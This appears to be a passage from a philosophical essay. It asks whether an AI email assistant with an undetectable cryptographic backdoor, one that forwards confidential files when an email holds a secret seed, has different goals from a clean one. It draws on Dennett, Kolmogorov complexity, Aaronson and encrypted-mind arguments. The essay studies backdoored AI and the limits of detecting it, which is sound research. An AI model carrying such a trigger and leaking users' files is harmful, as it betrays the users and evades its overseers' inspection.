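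The physical facts about B include what it would do with an email containing the seed, so Lewis's interpreter knows that A and B differ. It is less clear that their goals differ. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind with other members. Lewis's general view was that what a mental state is depends on the role it typically plays in creatures of that kind. If B's kind is email assistants in general, which normally keep files confidential, B looks like a helpful assistant with a fault. If its kind is this supplier's line of backdoored products, forwarding files when the seed arrives is normal for the kind and looks more like part of B's purpose.

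### Dennett's bars and dots

Daniel Dennett's interpreter takes the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. The main benefit is that this saves a huge amount of effort. You can easily predict that someone will duck when you throw a brick at them, but you have no hope of calculating it from the light reaching their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are real because this kind of prediction exploits a real pattern in behaviour.

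To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett uses six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program drew black and white bars in every picture, then added different amounts of noise. The bars are obvious in the clearest picture, but nobody can see them in the noisiest, called F. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A clear picture takes fewer bits to send as "bars, with the following exceptions". If nine dots are wrong, naming them takes about 90 bits. For F, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing.

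Dennett writes that we should take seriously the apparent self-contradiction in the phrase "indiscernible pattern", because a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. Two pages later he writes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The remarks seem to lead to the same conclusion about F, where nobody can see the bars and describing them saves no space. But the noise in the pictures was only pseudorandom. Dennett points out in a footnote that a computer's random-number generator is a short routine, and that anyone who has its description can reproduce the entire series. The noise in F therefore has a pattern of its own, though it looks patternless. With only 900 dots, the generator's code might take more space than it saved, but in a picture of a million dots, the code and the starting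 seed would be far shorter than the dot-by-dot list. That picture contains a real pattern if a short description is enough, but it may not if a pattern must also be a candidate for recognition.

An analyst can work out the seed of many ordinary generators from their output, so they illustrate the conflict less clearly than a cryptographic generator, whose seed no efficient analyst can recover.

### Short descriptions that nobody can find

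How often the remarks conflict depends on the same assumption that supports much of cryptography. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string x is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x). Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces strings that are hard to compress well. More exactly, for strings of n bits from this source and some constant c, every efficient compressor has more than one chance in a hundred of failing to find a program shorter than

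K(x) + c · log² n.

The source in the proof tosses a coin. On heads it outputs n truly random bits, and on tails it outputs n bits from a pseudorandom generator whose seed has at most n^(1/3) bits. When n is a million, the seed has at most 100 bits. Leaving aside constants, a good compressor would shrink the generator's strings to well under 1,000 bits but could barely shorten the random ones. The compressed lengths would therefore distinguish the two kinds of string, which no efficient program can do if the generator is secure.

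If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient program could find nearly the shortest description of most strings produced by any efficient source, at least for infinitely many string lengths. Dennett's two remarks would then rarely conflict in practice.

Requiring the short program to be fast doesn't make it easy to find. A generator with its seed filled in is both short and fast, and the only difficulty is finding the seed. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) studied the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a fixed polynomial number of steps. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for at least a small share of strings (one over some polynomial in the string's length).

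### Recognizable to whom?

Dennett could keep both remarks by counting a pattern as recognizable if someone with the right knowledge could recognize it. Several of his examples support this reading. Chess experts see at a glance arrangements that novices miss, and creatures with other senses might perceive patterns that are invisible to us but "there all along". Someone who has a generator's seed is like the chess expert. This reading doesn't make every string patterned, even though anyone can "recognize" a string they have memorized. The seed's holder can predict a million bits after memorizing only 100, whereas a random string of a million bits has to be memorized almost in full. On this reading, B's trigger rule is a real pattern because the supplier can recognize it.

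James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition that has the same result. McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) explains that they require a real pattern to support predictions from a perspective that someone could physically occupy. A computer that searches all 2¹²⁸ seeds may be physically impossible, but one that already stores the right seed is possible. Their definition also uses *logical depth* to limit the number of steps it takes to run the shortest program, but it doesn't limit the work of finding that program.

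Other passages in Dennett connect patterns more closely to what observers can do. He imagines a chess-playing computer built inside Conway's Game of Life and compares someone looking for it among the cells to a cryptographer with a new ciphertext. He writes that the patterns are there if we are lucky or clever enough to hit on the right perspective. Against a secure cipher with a 128-bit key, cleverness doesn't help, and each guess at the key has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. Dennett also defends the intentional stance on the grounds that it saves computation, but a pattern saves no computation for people who can never find it.

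Under what Wallace (2024) calls "Dennett's Criterion" in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, whether a pattern is real depends on how useful theories that include it are for explanation and prediction. Fluids count as real, even though they consist of atoms, because nobody could in practice predict their large-scale behaviour without fluid dynamics. The supplier's theory that B forwards files when an email contains this particular seed is very reliable. Everyone else can only form the theory that *some* email would make B forward files, which is true but doesn't let them predict a leak in response to any email they know how to write.

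*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines information relative to an observer's computing power. It divides the information in data into structure that a limited observer can learn, called *epiplexity*, and a part that the observer can't predict. For example, an observer who can't simulate every cell in the Game of Life can still learn how the larger moving shapes behave. Without the seed, a strong generator's output falls in the unpredictable part. By this measure, B's helpfulness is structure that its users can learn, but its trigger rule isn't unless someone reveals the seed. However, Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to compare training data, and it measures only what an observer can learn, which may not be everything the data contains.

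### Which behaviour counts as the data?

Whether a description counts as short or long depends on the data it describes, so the answer is different for a record of what an assistant has done than for a list of everything it would do.

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, offer a test that can be applied to both. Let K(D | P) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

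K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The description "helps its users" is simpler than "helps its users unless an email contains the seed". No email has contained the seed so far, so adding the second description to the first doesn't make the record of B's work any easier to describe. The second description is therefore dispensable, and the best description of B is the same as the best description of A.

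Wallace, however, takes beliefs in Dennett's sense to be patterns in a system's behavioural *dispositions*, which include its responses to emails that nobody has sent. Suppose, for simplicity, that every email has 1,024 bits and the seed must fill 128 fixed positions. If B misbehaved on only one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible emails, the easiest way to record this would be to name that email, and the exception would be like a single wrong dot in Dennett's bars. But B misbehaves on all 2⁸⁹⁶ emails that contain the seed, and a rule not much longer than the seed covers them all. The trigger rule is therefore a real pattern, by Dennett's definition, in the full table of responses.

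Two real patterns can coexist in the same data, and Dennett thinks this sometimes leaves no fact about what a person believes or wants. In his example, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run and treat their mistakes as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett argues, this need not show that his interpretation was closer to the truth. Jones may have been right in other disagreements, and there may be no pattern in who was right that either could use to improve. In that case, Dennett thinks, no deeper fact determines which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs.

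B differs from Ella because the competing interpretations of B are not tied. An interpretation that includes the trigger rule predicts B's behaviour as well as the simpler one does for ordinary emails, and better for emails with the seed. Dennett's argument for indeterminacy therefore doesn't apply, and if unfindable patterns can be real, there is a settled difference between the two assistants' behaviour.

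That still doesn't make it a difference in goals. Dennett allows interpreters to accept some errors in return for a simpler theory. The theory that B just wants to help is simpler, and in this example it fails on one possible email in 2¹²⁸. An interpreter could reasonably say that A and B have the same goal and that B has a fault. But the supplier, who can produce the emails on which the simpler theory fails, has good reason to prefer the more complicated one.

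McAllister points out that any set of data can be divided into a pattern and a remainder in endlessly many ways, and argues that every such pattern reflects something in the world. B's behaviour, for example, can be described as "always helpful" with a little noise or as "helpful unless triggered" with no noise. If he is right, both patterns are real, and we need some other basis for deciding which one is B's goal.

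### Millhouse's criterion

*Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2022) proposes a more demanding test than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. A summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a researcher, illustrates the danger of elaborate interpretations with a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which researchers found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

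The test is meant to exclude patterns that the interpreter has added. With a long enough list of special rules, someone could match almost any network to almost any description. Millhouse had already applied a similar idea to computers in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), which ranks rival interpretations of a machine by their Kolmogorov complexity. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an interpretation must also respect counterfactuals, so if the abstract machine would respond in a certain way to some other input, the physical system must respond in the corresponding way.

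Backdoors can pass this test easily. The example Fourier-feature classifier, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, has at most 10²⁴⁰ candidate keys, so fewer than 800 bits are enough to specify the right one. The first layer's weights, at 32 bits each, total 32 million bits. The interpretation "reverses its decision when someone adds this vector to the input" is therefore very short compared with the network, and almost no clean network can be described this way. Because the interpreter adds so little, the pattern is very different from the dead salmon's signal.

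But a short rule can be hard to find. If the lattice assumption holds, no polynomial-time method reliably finds the key, even though it would fit in a short text message. Millhouse told the Santa Fe Institute that the paper should make people reflect on "how much interpretive work we do". That work could be the length of the finished interpretation or the effort of finding it. The criterion measures length, so it counts B's trigger rule as well instantiated however long it would take to find.

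This account gives a firmer answer about A and B than Dennett's does. B has a short, faithful interpretation that includes the trigger rule, and A does not. If an interpretation has to be right about every counterfactual, "B always helps" is false. If it only has to be nearly right, "B always helps" is still a slightly shorter interpretation with an extremely rare error, and B again has the same goal as A, with a fault.

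The criterion would not distinguish every backdoored model from its clean counterpart. In the planted-collision networks of 2026, matrices with no planted vector still contain vectors that work as well as a planted one. The same kind of short interpretation fits both the clean and backdoored networks, so they have the same pattern by this criterion and differ only in what their makers know.

### Dispositions that may never show

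The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines desiring an outcome as being disposed to do things that would produce it if one's beliefs were true. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and B is disposed to forward files even if nobody sends the seed.

However, that disposition fits several combinations of beliefs and desires. B may want to help its users but have a fault, or it may want to serve the supplier and take the seed as proof that the supplier is asking. B would respond to every email the same way in either case, so even someone who knew the seed couldn't tell which was true by sending it. They would need other evidence, such as whether B looks for another way to make the transfer when something blocks it, because having a goal involves more than a fixed response to a trigger.

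Alternatively, the seed might give B a desire it doesn't have now. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a dead wire connected to a device that makes the wire live whenever something touches it. The wire would shock you if you touched it, but it isn't live beforehand. B could be similar, because the seed makes its obfuscated program switch from an honest model to a malicious one. Until then, only the honest model's answers reach the user. It seems at least as accurate to say that the seed replaces a helpful system with a harmful one as to say that the program secretly wants to leak the files.

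If every disposition counted as part of what a system wants, models that nobody has tampered with would also have strange goals. Clean classifiers have adversarial examples, and A probably has some odd string of characters that would make it do something harmful. By that standard, hardly any system would simply want to help.

On the other hand, it would be wrong to ignore a disposition just because nothing has triggered it. A bodyguard who has agreed to betray his employer on hearing a code word is disloyal even if nobody ever says it. But the agreement already affects what he does. He may turn down a better job to stay close to his employer, or lie about whom he met last week. B's trigger rule has no such effect on how it handles ordinary emails. If it did, the case for saying that B has a different goal from A would be stronger, and testers might have more to detect.

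### Do language models have beliefs and desires at all?

All of this assumes that an assistant has goals, which Goldstein and Levinstein leave as an open question for language models. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally. For example, researchers could read the state of each square on an Othello board from the internal activity of a model trained only on lists of moves, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein are less certain that language models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, test their work and revise plans that fail. But pretraining, later training, standing instructions and the user's request all shape what they do, so they may have competing dispositions with no single set of desires behind them.

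They think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. B is an extreme case of this instability, but it is harder to observe than ordinary instability because B behaves stably on every email that anyone other than the supplier is likely to send.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem. One is that each session with a language model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent produced when B receives the seed would then be different from the one that answered yesterday's emails, and all the agents that users had met would share A's goal. The other is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varying behaviour. For B, that goal might be to obey the supplier, which ordinarily requires it to be helpful.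 A and B would then have had different goals all along. B responds in the same way under both replies, so whether the assistants' goals differ depends on which reply we accept.

The main rival to interpretationism is *representationalism*, the view that beliefs and desires are internal representations with the right causal roles. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question about language models to be easier to settle on this view, because people have perfect access to a model's internal workings and will come to understand them better. But B's buyer can already read every weight and still can't find the pattern. Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides representations as well as obfuscation does, so Goldstein and Levinstein's optimism may still be justified for the language models people use.

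## Can something be fixed by the physical facts and still be infeasible to work out?

The buyer of assistant B has its complete description, which determines what B would do with every possible email, but can't work out which emails would make it leak files. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that this kind of limit matters philosophically as well as practically. Philosophers have learned a great deal from computability theory, the study of whether any procedure could solve a problem, however long it took. Aaronson thinks complexity theory, the study of whether a procedure could solve it in a reasonable time, will be even more relevant to them.

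One of the essay's examples is David Hilbert's hope for a mechanical procedure that would decide every mathematical statement. Gödel, Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. But in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked about the narrower problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always solve this by trying every string up to that length. For n = 1,000, it would have to check about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which would take longer than the universe will take to decay into black holes and radiation. If a fast method existed, machines could take over much of the work of mathematicians despite the results of the 1930s. Whether one exists is essentially the P versus NP question.

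Aaronson describes the gap between polynomial and exponential time as a "middle ground" between two other distinctions. The difference between n and 2n steps is too small to matter, since it may depend on the choice of machine. Distinguishing only between finitely and infinitely many steps is too coarse, because it ignores the difference between finding a solution and checking one.

### Knowing a number

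In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet nobody would say this prime was known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is efficiency. A known algorithm writes out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but no known algorithm provably finds the next prime with similar efficiency. "The seed that makes B leak files" resembles the description of the next prime, because it refers to something definite that B's buyer has no feasible way to write down.

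Efficiency also helps with the problem of *logical omniscience*. Formal theories of knowledge usually assume that people who know some facts also know everything that follows from them. Under that assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. Robert Stalnaker pointed out that people may know a fact when asked about it in one way but not in another. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content.

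Aaronson proposes that knowing an answer often means having a fast method for a whole family of similar questions. People have a fast method for multiplication problems, like the first question, but no fast method is known on ordinary computers for factoring problems, like the second. Someone can therefore know how to solve one kind of problem without knowing how to solve the other.

Someone who knows a few methods does not automatically know every method. In 1965, Alan Cobham listed basic operations and rules for combining them that generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. A person who had mastered every combination would still be unable to compute most functions.

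Aaronson acknowledges difficulties with the proposal. The question "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a family of questions that people find hard, but also to the easy family of questions about numbers ending in 0, so what people know depends partly on which family they recognize. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is a constant, it technically counts as polynomial. The theory works best for questions that can grow without limit.

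B's buyer can find out what B would do with any given email by running B on it, but they can't feasibly work out which email would make B leak, even though the same program determines both answers.

### Reading chess into a waterfall

Aaronson also applies complexity theory to an argument, made in different versions by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that computations have no meaning of their own. Suppose a waterfall has many possible starting states, each leading to a different final state. An observer can label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall plays chess. Other labels would make it factor numbers or simulate another waterfall. If any such labeling counts, what a system computes seems to depend entirely on the observer.

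The problem with this appears when someone tries to use the waterfall to win a game of chess. The player would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water, then translate the final state into a move. But the labels already contain the good moves, so whoever prepared them has solved the chess problem. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consulted a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that didn't. The claim that a system plays chess is meaningful only if the translation is too simple to play chess by itself.

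B's trigger rule passes this test. To use the rule, the supplier writes the seed into an email, sends it and sees where the files go. The supplier doesn't choose or forward any files, so B must be doing both. The test limits how much work it takes to use an interpretation, and Millhouse's criterion limits how long the interpretation can be, but neither limits how much work it takes to find one.

Some philosophers give efficiency a larger role. A table that listed a suitable reply at every point in every possible conversation up to some maximum length could pass for a person, although it would not fit in the observable universe. They argue that the table would understand nothing, whereas a compact program that gave the same replies would need concepts and an ability to reason. On this view, whether a system has a mind could depend on whether its size grows polynomially or exponentially with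 the length of the conversation. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but is reluctant to take a position.

### Computing on encrypted data

The essay leaves open what *fully homomorphic encryption* implies for the meaning of computations. This is a way of performing any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009. A simple scheme from 2010 shows the idea. The secret key is an odd number p, and the encrypted form of a bit b is

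c = b + 2r + pq,

where r is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt c, the holder of the key divides it by p and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1, and an even one means 0.

If p is 101, for example (real keys are far longer), 5057 could be an encryption of 1 and 3741 an encryption of 0. Someone who doesn't know p can still add the two numbers to get 8798, which leaves a remainder of 11 and so decrypts to 1. They can also multiply them to get 18,918,237, which leaves a remainder of 28 and decrypts to 0. Addition computes XOR and multiplication computes AND, and any computation can be built from these two operations. The remainders grow with each step, and decryption becomes unreliable once they would exceed p. Gentry solved this by periodically refreshing the numbers using an encrypted copy of the key.

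Aaronson's 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment by a former student, Andy Drucker, in which a computer runs a simulation of your brain in this encrypted form and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Would it be producing your consciousness?

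### The key nearby, far away and destroyed

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues that it probably would. Taylor assumes that an ordinary computer program can be conscious, and that no physically possible computer, including a quantum computer, can break the encryption in polynomial time. Taylor also assumes *natural supervenience*, meaning that each possible physical state of the universe comes with exactly one mental state. "Mental state" here covers all the minds in the universe, though Taylor is mainly interested in their beliefs.

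Let r be a complete description of reality, f(r) the physical state and g(r) the mental state. Natural supervenience then implies that there is a function h such that

h(f(r)) = g(r).

In other words, the physical state fixes the mental one. It doesn't follow that anyone could compute h efficiently.

Taylor then considers three positions for the key:

1. **The key is next to the computer.** Anyone can decrypt the results, so the encryption hides nothing in practice and is just another layer of software. Suppose a company runs simulated workers in encrypted form and decrypts their reports at the end of the day. It would be strange if this gave the company all of their work, perhaps including essays about consciousness, without any of them having experienced anything.
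2. **The key is a light-year away.** Someone moves the key one centimetre at a time. If distance mattered, consciousness would have to vanish at some particular centimetre or fade gradually, and in either case the computer would behave exactly as before. The owner could also bring the key back later and read the results.
3. **Someone destroys the key.** If this ended the computer's consciousness, a mind would depend on a distant event that had no effect on it. And if somebody later guessed the key, consciousness would presumably have to return, although guessing a key is nothing like the thinking that went on in the simulation.

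If all three steps are right, the computer has mental states that nobody can efficiently work out from the physical state of the universe. Someone with unlimited computing power could work them out by trying every key. Taylor expects almost all the wrong keys to produce noise.

That expectation matters because if many keys produced different but equally coherent minds, the physical state might not determine which mind was there. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* raised a related problem. Known schemes need a public key to keep a long computation running. If a simulation could continue without one, the same string of bits might contain a different valid history for each possible private key. Taylor's argument is therefore safer if only the private key is destroyed.

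The encrypted mind may have access to information that outsiders can't feasibly decrypt. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes an example by Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the private one. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key and lets it read the emails inside the encryption. If the upload is conscious, it experiences reading them in plain text. But it would need at least exponential time to tell anyone outside what it read, since any faster method would break the encryption. Aaronson comments that this is now a question about the philosophy of mind rather than physics.

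### Taylor's trilemma

Taylor summarizes the result as "mind exceeds physics", meaning that a mind can know something that nobody could efficiently compute from the physical facts. The next question is whether anyone could efficiently compute what the mind knows from *all* the facts about reality, which may include more than physics describes. Taylor sees three possibilities.

On path A, nobody could work out the experiences from the physical facts, even with all the computing power in reality. Taylor calls this "mind exceeds reality" and finds it the least intuitive option. If experiences are real, something must produce them, but on this path that seems to require an enormous extra computation with nowhere to take place.

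On path B, reality has more computing power than physics does. For example, we might be living in a simulation run on a machine that can break codes our computers can't. Taylor compares this to creatures in Conway's Game of Life who encrypt their messages with RSA, a common encryption method that a quantum computer in our universe could break. Path B is incompatible with strict physicalism, the view that physical facts are the only facts. It also leaves unclear why we are in a universe with only quantum computing power.

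On path C, reality contains extra information, perhaps including facts about minds and other large-scale structures, from which the mental states are easy to compute. This also conflicts with strict physicalism. Physicists leave such facts out of their basic theories because the microscopic facts determine them in principle. Taylor worries that the large-scale facts may then be impossible to recover in practice, so leaving them out would lose something real.

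Taylor thinks path B has the fewest conceptual problems but is not confident in either B or C. Taylor tentatively rejects strict physicalism because both paths conflict with it.

### Does being real require being easy to compute?

The simplest reply is to accept path A and deny that it is strange. J Bostock, commenting on Taylor's post, saw no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Physicalists usually claim that the physical facts determine the mental ones, which requires h to exist but not to be fast to compute. If they are right, "mind exceeds reality" is a misleading name for path A, because the path involves only real facts, some of which are hard to derive from others.

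Another reader argued that the same problem would arise for a rainbow. The state of the air and the light fixes how a rainbow looks to an observer, but even a being who knew the position of every particle might be unable to compute its appearance efficiently. Nobody concludes from this that rainbows involve something beyond physics. If the argument worked, it would also apply to weather, living things and economies.

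Taylor replied that these cases may not be hard in the relevant sense. Future turbulence is hard to predict, but the present large-scale flow is fairly easy to read from the present positions of the particles. Working out a small animal's anatomy from a detailed scan might be laborious, but there is no sign that it would take more than polynomial time. Encryption, by contrast, is designed to be hard. If rainbows turned out to be equally hard, Taylor would apply the same trilemma to them.

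Taylor's underlying reason for expecting efficiency is that some process must be producing our experiences. When we see the result of a difficult computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume that a computer did the work. But the encrypted simulation requires no infeasible work, because encrypting the brain and running each step both take polynomial time. Only translating the result without the key takes longer. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, and the product still has those factors after everyone has forgotten them, without any computer having to factor it.

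Taylor could answer that an experience differs from a factor because someone has direct access to the experience. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. If that access is part of the encrypted process, the process already explains it. If the access requires decryption, something would have to do the decrypting.

### Denying that the encrypted mind exists

Other critics reject the earlier steps. In the comments on *celene s thoughts on consciousness*, one participant suggested that the decryption might be performing the real computation, since a sufficiently elaborate "decryption" could turn any text into a record of any computation. This repeats the waterfall argument, and a similar reply applies. In the 2010 scheme, someone with the key needs only one division for each encrypted bit, however complicated the computation was. Another participant added that if the right key is recognizable,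 even someone without it can decrypt by guessing and checking, a process that takes very little memory and does not resemble thinking.

Vanessa Kosoy, in the comments on Aaronson's post about Alice, argued that Alice has no experiences inside the encryption unless, perhaps, she knows the private key. Kosoy's argument uses a rule from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* for deciding which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if different outputs from the program would have meant a different physical history. The test uses Alice's own model of the world. Without the private key, she can't predict how a change in her behaviour would change the encrypted states, which look random to her, so by this rule the universe isn't running her.

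Kosoy's rule avoids the trilemma by making feasibility a condition for a mind to exist. But it also implies that no computer ran the simulated employee in Taylor's example, even though the company could decrypt a full day of the employee's work.

Aaronson suggests a different requirement, that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events into permanent large-scale records. Those events would not be encrypted even if the program was, so they could leak information about it. A perfectly sealed simulation might therefore not be conscious. He offers this as a speculation that would solve several puzzles at once.

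A commenter in the LessWrong discussion took the intermediate position that the encrypted mind is conscious but counts for less the longer its key is, because locating it takes more information. With a 128-bit key, its weight would be smaller by a factor of about 2¹²⁸. This view avoids a sharp line between minds and non-minds, but it implies that encrypting a simulation of someone makes their suffering almost irrelevant.

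### From an encrypted mind to a hidden trigger

Part of Taylor's conclusion applies to assistant B without any assumptions about consciousness, because B's code also determines something that no efficient method can recover from the code. Adele Lopez similarly suggested in a comment on Taylor's post that a simulated robot with sensors and basic reasoning could replace the conscious mind in the argument.

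The steps about the key carry over too. The supplier could keep the seed in a drawer, send it to another galaxy or burn the only copy, and B would still forward the files if an email happened to contain the seed. A lucky guess would confirm this, so we don't need intuitions about where minds can be. But if the seed were burned, nobody could use the trigger rule to predict a leak, which matters if Dennett's criterion makes a pattern's reality depend on its usefulness.

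The trilemma depends on somebody having access to the hidden facts, so it doesn't apply to B. An encrypted mind may know what it is thinking, but B has no comparable access to its trigger. B's code checks each email for the seed but never contains or computes it. If the supplier destroyed the only copy, the seed might not be recorded anywhere. It would then be like the forgotten factors of a large number. Taylor agrees that a fact that nobody observes can be hard to compute without being puzzling.

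The encrypted mind is also thinking now, whereas B's trigger rule concerns what would happen if a certain email arrived. B may not want to leak anything until then, just as Martin's dead wire becomes live only when something touches it.

Obfuscation hides how B works but leaves its replies readable, so an interpreter can at least start from what B does. Homomorphic encryption also hides the replies, so without the key, an interpreter who relied on observed behaviour would have nothing to interpret, even if the encrypted system were pursuing an elaborate plan.

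Such a system would be much closer to Taylor's encrypted mind than B is, because it could have goals already guiding its reasoning. But there is less reason to expect one to arise by accident. *Representation biases* (2025) uses homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute without easily readable internal representations. It adds that the method is too slow for many practical uses, and suggests that such limits may push both brains and trained networks towards simpler representations.

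## Is intractable discrimination a third category between ignorance and the absence of a fact?

Assistant B, from the earlier example, forwards confidential files if an email contains a secret seed, and assistant A does not. Without the seed, no polynomial-time tester can tell which is which noticeably better than by guessing. This is best seen as a special kind of ignorance, because there is a fact about which assistant has the trigger, and the computational barrier affects only who can find it out. It would be a third category only if a system's goals depended on what a feasible interpreter could discover, a claim that is hard to apply to a single model.

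### Two versions of the proposal

A yes-or-no question about a system is a case of intractable discrimination if it meets three conditions:

1. The complete physical description of the system fixes the answer.
2. Some test would give the right answer with near certainty.
3. When chance picks the system from a given distribution, no polynomial-time tester who has the description does more than negligibly better than guessing.

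If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some questions meet all three conditions, including whether an obfuscated assistant has a trigger. The disagreement is over what follows from this. A modest version of the proposal treats intractable discrimination as a kind of ignorance different enough from other kinds to need its own name. A bold version treats it as a separate status, on which it would be wrong to say either that there is no fact about the trigger or that there is an ordinary fact that testers have missed.

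None of the works discussed so far defends the bold version by name. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, trace unclear cases to limits on knowledge, to language or to the world itself, but they leave room for the bold version by adding in a footnote that there may be other sources. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, come closer by proposing that "possible in practice" should mean "possible in polynomial time", but they are writing about arithmetic. The arguments for the bold version below are therefore reconstructions that apply published views to a subject their authors did not discuss.

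### Ignorance that more evidence doesn't reduce

If you don't know how many coins are in a jar, you can count them or ask someone who has. Ignorance about B's trigger is different because, given the assumptions, a theorem implies that every feasible tester who lacks the seed shares it. The tester already has every weight, so there is no further evidence to collect from the model itself.

Suppose a test gives a positive result for a clean assistant with probability 0.3, and for a backdoored one with probability 0.3 + 2⁻⁸⁰. A buyer who initially gives a backdoor a probability of 0.5 should raise it by less than 10⁻²⁴ after a positive result. Running many more tests won't help, because a polynomial number of polynomial-time tests is itself a polynomial-time test, which the theorem also covers. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must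 assume the risk of a backdoor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* draws a distinction that helps to classify such cases. In a *relative* borderline case, the question has an answer but our means of finding it are incomplete. For example, detectives could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. In an *absolute* borderline case, the question is incomplete, so no possible inquiry could settle it, as when we ask for the smallest number of grains that makes a heap.

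B's trigger is a relative case, since an exhaustive search would find it. It is an unusual one, though, because the proof rules out finding it by any efficient method of examining the weights, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A defender of the bold version could argue that an inquiry nobody could ever complete isn't a possible inquiry, which would make the trigger an absolute case.

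Barnes and Williams suggest another way to support the bold version. They propose that people recognize an unclear case by its effects on their attitudes, such as hedging when asked for an answer, and that those effects could have different causes. Perhaps intractability is one, since every feasible tester hedges about B, much as everyone hedges about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

However, the attitudes differ in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field thinks it would be irrational to worry that you became old a moment ago by crossing some exact boundary. But a company can rationally fear that its assistant has a trigger, and it might buy insurance or keep its most sensitive files off the system. People take such precautions when they think there is a fact and that it may be bad news.

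### What a single query shows

Suppose an employee of the supplier reveals the seed on Tuesday. The company sends it to B, and B forwards the files. Everyone would conclude that B already had the trigger on Monday, when nobody outside the supplier could have found it.

Absolute borderline cases are different. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, has the man been decapitated? A speaker could announce that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but this would only substitute a different question with the same wording. The email to B answers the company's original question without changing the meaning of "trigger".

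The query on Tuesday could reveal a fact only if that fact already existed on Monday. A defender of the bold version can reply that the query only checks a seed someone already has and doesn't help a tester find one. This is true, but it concerns how hard the answer is to find, not whether there is one.

Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a similar way to separate ignorance from vagueness. We hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and even someone who knew all the relevant facts would hesitate. We also hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but only because we don't know. A tester who knows every weight in B still can't say whether it has a trigger, because the tester hasn't been able to derive from the weights what B would do with the seed. That is also a relevant fact, and someone who knew it would answer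 at once, so the tester's hesitation comes from ignorance, as it does in the galaxy case.

Such a person might still be unsure whether B *wants* to leak files or just has a fault. That uncertainty would have nothing to do with computation, since the person already knows the seed and how B responds to it. Barnes and Williams allow that a single case can be unclear for several reasons, and this seems to be such a case. Disclosing the seed removes some of the uncertainty about B's goals but may not remove all of it.

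### If goals depend on a feasible interpreter

The best argument for the bold version starts from interpretationism, the view that having a goal means being best interpreted as having it. Adding a limit on computation gives this reconstruction:

1. Two systems differ in their goals only if a feasible interpreter could find a difference that matters to interpreting them.
2. No feasible interpreter could find such a difference between A and B.
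3. Therefore A and B do not differ in their goals.

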